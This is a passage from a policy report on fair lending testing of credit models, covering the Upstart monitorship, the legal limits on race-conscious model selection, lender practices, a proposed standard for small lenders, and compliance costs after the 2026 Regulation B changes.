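Lenders can avoid this by dividing the data into three parts: one to train the models, one to choose among them and one to test the chosen model once. Laufer and colleagues did this with up to 100 retrained models at a time. On income data, choosing the random forest with the smallest gap reduced the gap on fresh data by about one percentage point and slightly improved accuracy. On a much smaller German credit dataset, they found no significant reduction. Even on the income data, the chosen forest had the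 smallest gap on fresh data only 37 percent of the time. A lender searching in good faith can therefore reject a model that later turns out to be fairer, and Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing lenders for this.

### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart's model helps partner banks approve and price consumer loans, using applicants' education as well as their credit history. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants from colleges serving mainly minority students paid more than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this. On December 1, 2020, it made an agreement with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor the model. Under the agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), the monitor was to look for alternatives that maintained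 the model's predictiveness.

Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by average SAT and ACT scores to grouping them by graduates' income. It also adjusted the figures so that minority-serving colleges, as it defined them, matched other colleges on average. Nobody tested whether these changes narrowed the gap.

#### The data and the search

The monitor's second report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), used applicants from the first quarter of 2021 who met at least one partner bank's own requirements. It estimated sex from first names and race with BISG, using the weighting method. It gave every applicant the same loan amount and term so that differences in what people requested would not affect the results.

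The monitor searched for alternatives if an AIR was below 0.90 or a standardized price gap was above 0.30, provided the difference was also statistically significant. Only the approval rate for Black applicants met this test, and it did so again in later quarters. The monitor found no input that was a close proxy for race, though it could not rule out combinations of inputs. It did find pricing disparities for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, all below its threshold, although the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) states that it found none.

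The monitor searched for alternatives by trying many combinations of Upstart's inputs and retuning the model's settings for each. An alternative also had to pass ordinary validation, and it could not create a serious new gap for another group or predict another group's risk much less accurately.

The third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), compares Upstart's model with two alternatives. Upstart measured accuracy with a confidential error score that combined default and early repayment.

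| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Effect on AIR | Improved for Black and Hispanic applicants | Improved more, with every group at 0.90 or above |
| Loans accepted by applicants | Up 3.7% | Up 10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | Down 3.6% | Down 12.2% |
| Predicting default alone | About the same as Upstart's model | Missed more defaulters but wrongly flagged fewer good borrowers |

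The profit estimates assume that Upstart's model was exactly right about every borrower, which favors that model. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished. The monitor therefore recommended that Upstart use the same method for future versions.

#### The disagreement over accuracy

Upstart tested its models by dividing past loans into parts, training on all but one and measuring the error on the part left out. It repeated this until it had tested every part. Here is a made-up example with five parts:

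| Part left out | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the current model | 480 | 510 | 500 | 490 | 520 | 500 |
| Error of the alternative | 484 | 515 | 506 | 495 | 525 | 505 |

The monitor calculated the uncertainty in the current model's average, about 7 points in this example, and would accept any alternative within that range. The alternative, at 505, passes this test. Upstart compared the models part by part. The alternative is 4 to 6 points worse on every part, so the difference is almost certainly real and the alternative fails Upstart's test. For Upstart's actual model, the monitor's range was 10 points, so Model 2 passed and Model 4 did not.

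Upstart was right that its comparison is the better way to detect a difference, but the monitor was asking whether the difference mattered. The monitor pointed out that Upstart had launched its own model despite the same uncertainty about its performance. In another experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period as the training data but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This test was not fully independent, because the monitor had used later data to decide which inputs to remove.

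Both approaches have problems. The monitor's range depends on the amount of data, so a small lender with noisy results could accept a large loss, while a lender with precise results could accept almost none. Under Upstart's approach, an alternative will rarely pass because developers choose the original model for its score on the same measure. Upstart usually wanted an improvement of at least 1 point before updating its model, which suggests smaller differences had little practical value to it.

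Upstart argued that the monitor's approach would reduce accuracy by an unacceptable amount and that its banks and investors were unusually sensitive to errors. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that the two sides did not reach agreement. The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart, but warned that elaborate testing could become "window-dressing" if lenders almost never adopted an alternative model.

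Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations, including a search whenever an AIR fell below 0.90. Citing cost, it planned to use adversarial debiasing mainly when an AIR fell below 0.80, and the monitor did not check how well the method worked. Upstart also proposed lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, identified by neighborhood, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to collaborate on the program. In its public response, Upstart called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities" (National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*).

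The reports are unusually detailed about a real commercial model, but they omit the actual AIRs, so outsiders cannot tell how many more Black applicants Model 2 would have approved in exchange for its 4.8 points of error. The CFPB's 2025 findings on alternative models at credit card lenders also omit the AIRs.

### Whether race data may guide the search

Everyone in this dispute agrees that a lender may not put race into the model that scores applicants, but they disagree about whether it may use race to choose that model. Supporters argue that race affects only the developer's comparison of models. Once the model is in use, two applicants with identical files get identical scores. Relman Colfax presents the newer search methods as an extension of what lenders have long done with simpler models.

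Opponents reply that choosing a model because it approves more Black applicants is a decision based on race. In the example of the two equally accurate models, switching to the second means approving ten fewer white applicants, and those who lose approval could sue. Regulation B's new language about "advantaging" people strengthens their case. In the same rulemaking, the CFPB cited the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard, although it did so when restricting special purpose credit programs (Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026)).

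The closest Supreme Court case is probably *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employment case. New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Court held that this was disparate treatment unless the city had strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court said employers may consider how to make a test fair to everyone before they give it.

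No court has settled how *Ricci* applies to a credit model. Comparing candidate models during development looks more like designing a test, while replacing a working model solely because of its results by race looks more like throwing out the exam in that case. To justify a replacement, a mortgage lender can point to possible liability under the Fair Housing Act, but a car lender has a weaker argument now that Regulation B rejects disparate impact.

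The legal risk also depends on the method. A lender that drops a nearly useless input can defend the choice without mentioning race. A fairness term is harder to defend because estimated race directly affects the model's weights. For example, the trained model might favor a type of bank account that doesn't predict repayment but is more common among Black applicants. The account would then be a proxy for race, and the 2026 rule preserves liability for proxies, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A developer who uses a fairness term should therefore check that each input still predicts repayment within each group.

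Black and colleagues found that perceived legal tensions like these limit what fair lending teams achieve, and that lenders' search practices vary widely. The more cautious approach is to set an accuracy requirement in advance, compare results for every group and keep group data away from the system that makes decisions. The lender should also record a business reason for its choice and get legal advice before using a fairness term.

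### What to do when the lender cannot retrain the model

A lender that buys its score from a vendor can still change how it uses the score. For example, it can test different cutoffs and fixed rules on past applicants. Relman Colfax notes that a bank with a low maximum interest rate may deny more of Upstart's applicants, widening the approval gap, while a higher maximum may shift the gap from approvals to prices. The bank sets that maximum itself, so it can test other values without seeing the vendor's code.

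Another option is to switch scores. On the day the CFPB issued its 2026 rule, federal housing agencies announced that mortgage lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 immediately and FICO 10T later. These newer scores cover more borrowers and can reflect rent payments. An opinion article, American Banker's *Efforts to curb disparate impact continue despite regulatory easing*, calls the change an LDA "in all but name". That is plausible, but a lender should check it on its own applicants. A score of 660 may mean something different on each scale, so the lender should set cutoffs that approve the same share of applicants with each score, then compare default rates and AIRs.

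The lender can also add a second review for everyone who narrowly fails. A credit union might look at 12 months of rent and utility payments for all applicants who score up to 20 points below the cutoff, using the same written standard for each. It should track the results by group, because loan officers could reintroduce the bias it is trying to remove.

Samad and colleagues describe post-processing methods that adjust a finished model's output, so they work even when the vendor keeps the model secret. A US lender should not use the ones that set a different cutoff for each group, since those make an applicant's race or sex part of the decision.

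## Set the standards that regulators leave open

No federal agency has said how large a gap between groups requires a lender to act, or how much accuracy the lender should give up to narrow it. Lenders set their own rules, which vary widely, according to interviews by Black and colleagues. Different measures can also contradict each other. On one lending platform, Black borrowers paid higher interest rates than white borrowers, yet the lender earned less on their loans. A small lender should therefore write down its rules before it sees any results, and one page is enough.

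### Seven choices without a federal answer

| Choice | What federal law and agencies provide |
|---|---|
| Metric | The CFPB published a way to estimate race, but no preferred way to measure a gap |
| Gap that triggers action | Neither HUD's 2013 rule nor the 1994 joint policy statement sets a minimum |
| Accuracy to give up | The 2009 examination appendix mentions alternatives that are "approximately equally effective"; HUD declined to require equal effectiveness |
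| Groups to test | The statutes list protected characteristics without saying which ones need a statistical test |
| Frequency | In 2024 the CFPB called for "regular" testing |
| Who may see demographic data | No general rule, though the statute on small-business lending data keeps it from underwriters where feasible |
| What justifies a gap | HUD requires a substantial, legitimate interest without settling whether higher profit counts |

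Much of this wording appears in the legal survey by Gillis and colleagues and in two 2024 letters to the CFPB. The first letter, *Urgent Call for Regulatory Clarity*, is from Consumer Federation of America and Consumer Reports. The second, *Opportunities for the CFPB and FHFA to Reduce Discrimination in Financial Services*, is from the Innovation Council of the National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC), an advocacy group that signed it with four financial technology companies.

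Even a clear threshold would not suit every lender. Consumer Federation of America and Consumer Reports point out that subprime lenders, which accept a wider range of scores, tend to have higher adverse impact ratios (AIRs) than prime lenders using similar data. In the earlier example of a national score test, only the lender with the higher cutoff would have to look for alternatives under a threshold of 0.80.

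### How lenders have made these choices

Black and colleagues approached more than 100 people with experience testing for discrimination in financial services, some directly and others through referrals, and 35 agreed to interviews of up to an hour. By main role, they were 11 engineers, 10 vendors and other outsiders, 7 lawyers and 7 regulators. The researchers interviewed no state regulators and nobody from a smaller financial institution, and they finished before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B. Their findings therefore show what people at better-staffed firms said they did under the old rules, and some interviewees may have described their employers' work too favorably.

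**Metric.** Participants had no common measure of gaps between groups or of accuracy. They measured gaps with AIRs, standardized mean differences and marginal effects. For accuracy, some firms used AUC, and others used the share of correct predictions, a forecast of dollars lost, or the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic (KS), which is the largest difference between the cumulative score distributions of borrowers who default and those who repay. One engineer thought any reasonable test would do, because regulators had never named a correct one.

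Firms also differed in how large a gap had to be before they did further work. Gillis and colleagues report that some commentators consider a gap large enough to matter only if the AIR is below 0.90, the threshold Upstart adopted.

**Accuracy.** A few participants described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1 to 2 percent of the best. Other firms accepted no loss in performance, and a former regulator called them "0 change" companies. Some modelers would reject an alternative with a KS of 0.49 because the current model had 0.50. One vendor had heard modelers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful, though no lender could measure a difference that small.

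Two participants noticed that the same firms tolerated much larger losses when a model's performance declined over time. A firm might let performance fall by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining a model, yet refuse a smaller loss that would narrow a gap between groups. This inconsistency seems the best argument against zero tolerance for performance loss. Relman Colfax makes the same argument, noting that a lender may struggle to defend a limit that it ignores in routine monitoring. Gillis and colleagues describe lenders with other limits. Some accept any alternative within the current model's margin of error, and others accept one that still outperforms an earlier version of their system.

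Most firms set the limit case by case. Fair lending teams argued with the staff responsible for model performance, and business executives made the final decision. An executive could decide that a fairer model was not worth its cost and accept the legal risk.

**Search method.** Most participants said their firms mainly dropped one variable at a time and retrained the model. The former regulator said companies generally went no further. Several engineers considered this approach outdated for machine-learning models, and one had found adversarial debiasing far more effective. Firms often avoided such methods because they feared that using race during development would count as disparate treatment.

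Lenders mostly tested for bias by race and sex. One engineer said firms had little interest in working out tests for other characteristics because regulators seemed satisfied. Another described a two-by-seven grid of groups and said it was hard to narrow every gap at once.

**Frequency.** Black and colleagues report that firms ranked their models by risk and tested those closest to the consumer most thoroughly, but they do not report a common testing interval. Consumer Federation of America and Consumer Reports suggest searching for less discriminatory alternatives regularly and after major changes in the model or the economy. The two groups add that a lender with few applications may have to wait longer for enough new data.

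**Access to demographic data.** Many firms kept demographic data from the people who built the models, and some also withheld the test results. One engineer said modelers would learn only that they had to change a model, not what was wrong with it. Another left a job partly because of these restrictions.

Some firms have begun to loosen the rule. In one arrangement, the modelers finish their best model and then test it themselves. In another, they can check a draft with an automatic bias estimator that never shows them anyone's race. The firm limits the number of checks because someone who ran 150 versions could start to infer the demographic data.

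**Justification.** Some institutions defended a gap in lending outcomes by forecasting lost profit or by showing that other lenders did the same thing, but these defenses are risky. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) states that creditworthiness is the only business reason courts have accepted for such gaps. In 2008, for example, a federal court in Massachusetts rejected "market forces" as a defense for racial differences in loan terms. Relman Colfax considers it less settled which interests count as legitimate.

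Lenders did most of this work because of examinations. One lawyer said the firm searched for and documented fairer alternatives more to avoid an unpleasant examination than out of concern about lawsuits. Federal bank and credit union examiners have since largely stopped asking about disparate impact, so lenders have lost the main reason they gave for testing. Participants also admitted that some of the work was for show. A typical memo to regulators listed the model's variables, its performance, the test results and the reasons for rejecting any fairer alternative. An engineer who had also been a regulator saw a large difference between showing effort and wanting to find a better model.

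### Fixed thresholds or open standards

Lenders' staff, vendors and consumer advocates have all asked for clearer guidance, but they disagree about how specific it should be. Some practitioners in the interviews wanted a number for how much accuracy they could give up. Upstart, its monitor and the two civil rights and consumer groups in that agreement jointly asked regulators to explain how to assess alternatives. The NCRC Innovation Council wanted the CFPB to clarify what should trigger a search for alternatives and how often to repeat it. Four of the council's five signers sell lending or testing technology and would probably gain customers if searches were required.

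One reason to set fixed standards is to reduce lenders' uncertainty. Consumer Federation of America and Consumer Reports argue that small banks and credit unions avoid machine learning because they cannot tell what compliance requires. The two groups had also heard of employees who wanted to search for fairer models but met resistance from colleagues who feared that the search itself would create legal risk. A published threshold would help those employees. It would also let outsiders compare lenders, which is nearly impossible when hardly any two use the same procedure. Consumer Federation of America (2024) cites FinRegLab research that found firms "using their best judgment" because they had no federal guidance on testing methods.

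A fixed number could also reduce defensive paperwork. If a lender had to accept any alternative within 1 percent, its staff would have less reason to write long memos arguing that 0.8 percent was too much.

Supporters of leaving standards open want room for better methods. Black and colleagues describe a firm that, without set rules to follow, searched a much wider range of models than dropping variables allows. If regulators had approved a list of methods years earlier, they might have left that one out. Upstart wanted room for tailoring because of its investors. Other opponents of detailed rules worry that lenders would game them or that regulators would favor some vendors over others. The Consumer Federation of America and Consumer Reports reject these objections, but even they thought it was too early for the CFPB to set an explicit accuracy standard.

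The history of BISG supports both sides. Many lenders adopted it after the CFPB published its version, which shows that guidance can spread a practice. But the guidance also discouraged them from collecting better data.

The interviews suggest that leaving the search method open has worked better than leaving the accuracy limit open. A few firms used the freedom to experiment with methods, but the lack of a limit mostly led to arguments that fair lending staff often lost. The CFPB is unlikely to publish a limit now that it rejects disparate impact under ECOA. A lender can still get much of the benefit by setting its own limit in advance and leaving the search method open.

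### An audit in which the measures disagree

The choice of metric can change which group seems disadvantaged. Coots and colleagues obtained data from a large online platform that approves and prices personal loans without human review. Their main analysis covers 79,251 three-year loans made in 2019, and they also had 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023. The platform had used BISG to estimate race and first names to estimate sex.

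One study compared the lender's annual return on loans to each group, which reflects interest, defaults and the timing of payments. If the lender judges risk correctly and sets interest rates to match, returns should be similar across groups. A higher return from one group suggests that the lender charged that group too much for its risk.

| Group | Average annual percentage rate | Default rate | Lender's annual return |
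|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |

A simple price comparison would show Black borrowers paying 0.8 percentage points more than white borrowers. The lender's returns suggest that Black borrowers should have paid even more, given how often they defaulted. For women, the price comparison shows almost no difference from men, but the returns suggest that the lender overcharged them.

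Default rates alone would not show whether a lender held two groups to the same standard. Suppose the lender correctly approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10 percent. If most approved applicants in one group have a risk of 8 percent and most in another have a risk of 4 percent, the groups' default rates will differ even though the cutoff was the same.

Coots and colleagues traced the difference in returns partly to poor calibration, a mismatch between predicted and actual default rates. The platform would not share its own risk score, so they trained a substitute on the same inputs. This substitute underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. The platform's own prices followed the same pattern. Among borrowers paying the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

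The researchers also considered two other explanations for the differences in returns. The first was that the lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans. However, its targets for Black and male borrowers were among the highest, which should have made their loans more profitable. The second was that these groups shopped around more and accepted only good offers. The differences remained when the researchers estimated returns as if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested.

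Adding race and sex to the substitute model corrected its calibration, but it would have cut the approval rate for Black applicants by about 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. The approval rate for women would have risen by about 1.5 points. A lender could not legally use the corrected model. Coots and colleagues do not report actual approval rates by group, so the size of any existing approval gap is unknown, but the simulation shows that better calibration can lower a group's AIR. The correction raised the model's AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667, so a lender that watched AUC alone would have missed the miscalibration.

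Whether the old model favored Black borrowers depends partly on how fairness is defined. Coots and colleagues compare people who are equally likely to repay. The NCRC Innovation Council argues that links between race and default may reflect past discrimination in wealth and income, and that an accurate model would carry the effects of that discrimination forward. A disparate-impact claim starts with the difference in outcomes, and creditworthiness comes in afterward, so a lender has reason to measure both.

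The audit can miss some discrimination, since a lender that rejected minority applicants at random but priced the remaining loans correctly would pass. Borrowers also repaid these loans partly during the pandemic, which may have affected groups differently. A small lender could rarely repeat the analysis because it would have too few loans. With 50 loans to Black borrowers, a single default changes the default rate by 2 percentage points, which is most of the 2.7-point difference between Black and white borrowers in the table.

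### A one-page standard for a small lender

The standard below is for a lender that buys its credit scores and receives several hundred applications a year. Its numbers are judgments, and a lender with different products may need different ones. A lender should have a lawyer review the standard, partly because of Regulation B's new language about "advantaging" people. One lawyer in the interviews warned that testing without a legal duty can create risk. A lender that adopts a standard and then ignores it would also give a plaintiff useful evidence.

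The standard compares approvals without adjusting for creditworthiness, as Relman Colfax did in the Upstart tests, so a significant gap does not by itself show a violation.

| Choice | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Compare approvals by AIR and interest rates by standardized mean difference. Where numbers allow, also compare default rates at the same score. | Outcomes are where a legal claim would start. Default rates can show that the score misjudges a group. |
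| Trigger | Look for alternatives if an AIR is below 0.90 or a price gap is above 0.30, and the gap is statistically significant. If it is that wide but not significant, read the files and add next year's data. | The 0.80 rule comes from hiring. Small samples seldom give significant results, so a wide gap needs attention anyway. |
| Accuracy loss | Accept a drop of up to 0.01 in AUC on the same past loans. For a new cutoff, the board sets a dollar limit on extra expected losses beforehand. | On an AUC of 0.74, this is a 1.4 percent loss, within the range some larger firms accept. Most small lenders can estimate dollars more easily than AUC. |
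| Groups | Compare Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white applicants, women with men, and people aged 62 or over with younger ones. Read files instead if a group has fewer than 30 applicants. No alternative may create a significant new gap for another group. | BISG works reasonably well for these racial groups, and the lender already knows ages. Rates based on a few people mostly reflect chance. |
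| Frequency | Test before first use, every year, and after a change in the score version, cutoff or pricing. | Changes can create new gaps, while testing a small lender every month would add little information. |
| Access | The compliance officer keeps the group estimates. Whoever chooses the score or cutoff sees only group totals, for at most five options. Loan officers see neither. | Staff cannot fix a gap they know nothing about. The limit makes it harder to infer anyone's race or to pick a winner by luck. |
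| Justification | Show with data that the practice predicts repayment, and record the alternatives considered. Do not rely on industry custom or profit alone. | Courts have focused on creditworthiness, and a New Jersey mortgage lender must prove that no better alternative exists. |
| Decision | The chief executive decides within 60 days on any alternative that meets these rules and explains a refusal to the board in writing. | A deadline and a named person make it harder to shelve a fairer option quietly. |

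## Assess what the work costs small institutions

A one-page standard costs little to write, but a lender also has to pay someone to run the tests. In ten years of surveys, the smallest community banks attributed a larger share of their expenses to compliance than larger community banks did. Very little is known about how much of that spending goes to testing models for bias, or how many small lenders use machine learning to grant credit. The CFPB expects its 2026 rule to save lenders money but could not estimate how much.

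### Compliance costs by bank size

The best figures come from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the umbrella group for state regulators. Every year it asks community banks how much of certain expenses they attribute to compliance. Between 370 and 606 banks answered each year from 2015 to 2024, roughly a tenth of the industry. In *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?*, CSBS chief economist Siems (2025) matched their answers with their financial reports and sorted the banks into quartiles by size. In 2024, banks in the smallest quartile each had less than $188 million in assets, and those in the largest each had more than $922 million.

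The table gives the lowest and highest yearly averages for each group.

| Expense | Share due to compliance, smallest banks | Share due to compliance, largest banks | Years with a significant difference (5 percent level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 11.0–15.5% | 5.6–9.6% | 10 of 10 |
| Data processing | 16.5–22.4% | 10.1–14.0% | 10 of 10 |
| Legal | 16.8–31.1% | 13.7–20.8% | 1 of 10 |
| Accounting and auditing | 41.2–49.9% | 25.7–39.9% | 9 of 10 |
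| Consulting | 49.2–63.7% | 18.8–30.3% | 10 of 10 |

The personnel figures probably matter most, because salaries and benefits make up 54 percent of community banks' overhead, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. The consulting figures are more striking but harder to interpret, since a small bank may hire consultants for little besides compliance. For example, a bank with $150 million in assets might spend $40,000 on consultants, 55 percent of it for compliance, while a bank with $1.5 billion spends $600,000, 25 percent of it for compliance. The smaller bank's compliance share would be more than twice as high, but its compliance consulting would cost only about 1.5 times as much per million dollars of assets ($147 against $100).

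The bankers estimated these shares themselves, and they have an interest in showing that regulation is expensive. Even the banks in the largest quarter are community banks, so the data can't be used to compare small banks with national ones. The smallest banks also earned lower returns on assets in eight of the ten years, but Siems cautions that compliance costs may not be the reason.

Earlier research had similar findings. In a 2015 survey by the Federal Reserve and CSBS, compliance costs equaled 22 percent of community banks' net income (Dodd Frank Update, *Compliance costs make up 22 percent of community bank net income*, 2015). Siems also describes a 2016 study by Cyree, which found that bank holding companies with less than $5 billion in assets had more staff, higher salary costs and lower profitability after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Interest rates were unusually low in those years,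 so the effect of regulation is hard to isolate.

### How much of this could be model testing

In its next survey, CSBS (2025) asked banks how they divided their compliance spending. They spent 27 percent on safety and soundness, 25 percent on money laundering rules and 23 percent on consumer protection. The Community Reinvestment Act accounted for 10.2 percent, according to American Banker's *Community bankers say regulations no longer such big concern*. The 268 participating banks, from 32 states, were volunteers, and CSBS did not check how well they represented the industry.

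These figures allow a rough estimate for a small bank with $150 million in assets. Suppose its overhead is 3 percent of assets, or $4.5 million a year. If 54 percent of that pays for staff and 13 percent of staff costs go to compliance, the bank spends about $316,000 a year on compliance staff. If consumer protection takes the same share of compliance staff costs as of other compliance spending, it accounts for about $71,000, perhaps one employee. That person has to handle mortgage disclosures, deposit rules and every other consumer law as well as fair lending. Model testing can only be a small part of the current budget, so removing a duty to test would save little.

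### Small lenders that use machine learning

There is no reliable count of small lenders that use machine learning in underwriting. In CSBS's *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026), about 53 percent of respondents were piloting AI or using it in a limited way for specific functions, but those functions could be chatbots or fraud filters rather than credit models. The consulting firm Wolf & Company wrote in *Survey Results* (2026) that it started its own survey because information on banks' use of AI could still be "more anecdotal than analytical".

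In the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), NCUA officials said credit unions use other companies' AI for purposes including loan decisions. Representatives of the NCUA, a credit union and a credit union association said credit unions typically lack the resources to develop AI themselves. Upstart, Zest AI and Scienaptic have sold machine-learning underwriting to small lenders. The report does not give the number of data scientists credit unions employ, but a lender that cannot build a model probably has nobody on staff who could search for a fairer one.

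Bank and credit union trade associations told the GAO that the cost of AI could be prohibitive for smaller institutions. The GAO interviewed only six industry groups, four banks or credit unions and three technology companies, and it warns against generalizing from them. In an American Bankers Association survey, bankers also worried that avoiding AI would leave them more dependent on vendors and erode their own expertise (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA survey*, 2026).

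Federal examiners seldom objected to credit unions' use of AI between fiscal year 2020 and the GAO's review. The NCUA issued one document of resolution (a formal demand for corrective action) related to AI and sent a letter to a credit union whose AI program approved loans instantly without steps such as checking income. The OCC issued 17 comparable findings to banks. Credit unions may have had fewer problems, or examiners may not have known what to look for. The NCUA's guidance on models, last updated in 2016, covers only interest rate risk. The agency generally agreed with the GAO's recommendation to expand it.

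Large banks have the staff for this work but have not always done it thoroughly. When the OCC reviewed AI at seven large banks between 2019 and 2023, the banks provided limited information about their efforts to evaluate bias.

### The savings the CFPB expects

When the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, it predicted that lenders would spend less on testing and auditing models, documenting business needs, and evaluating alternatives. It also expected lower costs for examinations, training, and lawsuits. The CFPB said it knew of no data for reliably estimating these savings. One commenter suggested using the agency's records of examinations and remedies, but the CFPB replied that costs vary too much between examinations.

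The CFPB also assumed that lenders had been complying with the old rule. A credit union that never tested its score for disparate impact would save nothing on testing. Nobody knows how many small lenders were testing, and the CFPB gave its detailed instructions on models only to institutions it examined, which did not include community banks.

The CFPB estimated what it might cost a lender to adjust to the new rule. It started with an earlier rule on automated home valuations, which it had expected to cost a small nonbank lender $23,000 in the first year and a third of that, $7,667, in later years. The CFPB thought the lower figure was closer because lenders would only be updating existing policies. As a check, it took its estimates for policies and training under the small-business lending data rule, which total $5,600 to $9,600, and treated that range as an upper bound.

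The CFPB considers this a small one-time cost. For a bank with $385 million in assets that earns 1 percent on them, $7,667 is about 0.2 percent of a year's profit. For the average credit union with less than $100 million in assets, it is about 4 percent of a year's profit at the early 2025 earnings rate and 20 percent at the early 2026 rate. Lenders can avoid the cost by changing nothing, since the rule does not require them to stop testing. The CFPB agreed with commenters that the rule might affect smaller lenders more because they have fewer resources to manage legal and compliance risk.

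The CFPB lacked information on what small lenders spend on testing, but it certified that the rule would not impose significant costs on many of them. The certification meant it did not have to convene a panel of small businesses, which could have asked lenders for that information. NFHA says in its lawsuit that the CFPB wrongly skipped the panel.

One industry commenter told the CFPB that regulators and examiners had measured disparate impact inconsistently, and that credit unions had faced "unpredictable and shifting" findings. The complaint is plausible because no agency had set a threshold or a method, but a published standard would also have addressed it. A credit union trade association said its members had already developed policies and training for the old rule but would appreciate more flexibility.

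### Fixed costs and equal protection

Trade groups argue that rules with high fixed costs favor large lenders. The CSBS data support this for compliance in general, and it probably holds for model testing too, because analyzing 300 applications takes almost as much work as analyzing 30,000, and the smaller lender gets a less precise result. But a small lender also has less to test. If it buys one score and uses one cutoff, it does not need the testing program of a bank with dozens of models.

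The evidence that disparate-impact liability deters lenders from using helpful models is weaker. Some industry representatives told the GAO that uncertainty about regulation made companies cautious about AI. In the 2025 CSBS survey, however, about 78 percent of bankers called the cost of technology a very or extremely important risk, compared with 75 percent for regulation. They also named implementation costs as a significant barrier to AI, and removing a legal risk would not make the software cheaper.

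An AI company told the GAO that credit unions using its model reported a 40 percent increase in approvals for women and people of color. If that is right, deterring lenders from using such models would harm the people fair lending law is meant to protect. But an increase in approvals does not show that the gap between groups narrowed. If a model raised the approval rate from 50 to 70 percent for white applicants and from 40 to 56 percent for Black applicants, both rates would have risen by 40 percent and the adverse impact ratio (AIR) would still be 0.80.

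Consumer and civil rights groups argue that disparate-impact liability protects borrowers when intent is hard to prove, especially with automated models. Being denied a car loan hurts a borrower just as much when the lender is a small credit union. The 152 largest banks hold most of the industry's assets, so an exemption for small banks would leave most bank lending covered, but people in a town with one bank and one credit union could lose that protection.

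Rural borrowers have the most to lose from weaker rules for small lenders. The CFPB acknowledged that losing disparate-impact protection might hit some of them harder, partly because small and agricultural loans often depend on informal information about the borrower. The smallest banks in Siems's data held farm production loans worth 50 to 79 percent of their capital, depending on the year, compared with 10 to 24 percent for the largest banks. A statistical test of a credit score would catch little discrimination in loans that rely on informal information, but comparing loan files might catch more.

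Consumer advocates also told the CFPB that testing can pay for itself by revealing creditworthy customers a lender has missed. The CFPB answered that lenders will look for profitable customers without being required to. Neither side offered figures for small lenders. A credit union would probably need to make quite a few more good loans to cover an outside consultant's fee.

There is therefore a stronger case for giving small lenders simpler tests than for giving their borrowers fewer rights. The same law can apply to every lender, even if one tests by reading 20 files a year and another by training thousands of models.

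### Whether the relief of 2025 and 2026 lowers costs

Regulatory changes do reduce some costs for small lenders. Lenders no longer have to prepare for questions about disparate impact from most federal examiners, and the OCC has told community banks that they need not validate every model annually. Regulators also expect that as many as 188 more community banks may qualify for an examination every 18 months, a change Congress required in a housing bill (Sanneh (2026), in *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*). A bank previously examined every year would have two examinations in three years instead of three. The longer cycle is not specific to fair lending and would reach only about 4 percent of insured banks.

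How much a lender can save on model testing depends on where it operates and which loans it makes. A credit union that makes only car loans, in a state that does not recognize disparate impact for them, could stop comparing groups and save most of the cost, but it would risk a court restoring the old rule. A New Jersey bank that makes mortgages saves almost nothing, because both the Fair Housing Act and state law still apply. A lender that uses the same purchased score for mortgages and car loans saves little by dropping the car loans from its test, because the mortgage test already accounts for most of the cost.

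Several commenters made this point to the CFPB, including an industry group that supported the rule. One anonymous commenter expected that banks would not materially change how they organize their fair lending programs, because states and private parties could still bring claims. Consumer advocates thought the CFPB contradicted itself by promising lower costs while arguing that other laws would keep lenders' behavior the same. The CFPB replied that lenders would save on examinations in any case, but conceded that the rule "may not necessarily result in cost savings."

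Meeting ECOA's other requirements still costs money. For example, if a lender's scoring system uses age to predict risk, the commentary to Regulation B makes the lender responsible for validating the system on its own data once it has enough.

Bankers have become less optimistic about regulation since the relief began. CSBS's quarterly index of their expectations about regulatory burden, where anything above 100 is positive, reached a record 130 in early 2025. It fell eight points in the first quarter of 2026 and declined again in the second. CSBS (2026) said conditions "might not be easing as much" as the previous survey had indicated. The index measures expectations about all bank regulation, so it cannot show what lenders save on fair lending.

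State regulators could add some of the work back. State examiners can start from the common set of AI questions and document requests that Pape describes, and a small bank will need staff time to answer them. America's Credit Unions also notes that the CFPB called its 2025 withdrawals of guidance "not necessarily final", so a lender that dismantles its program may have to pay to rebuild it.

### Four ways to reduce the burden

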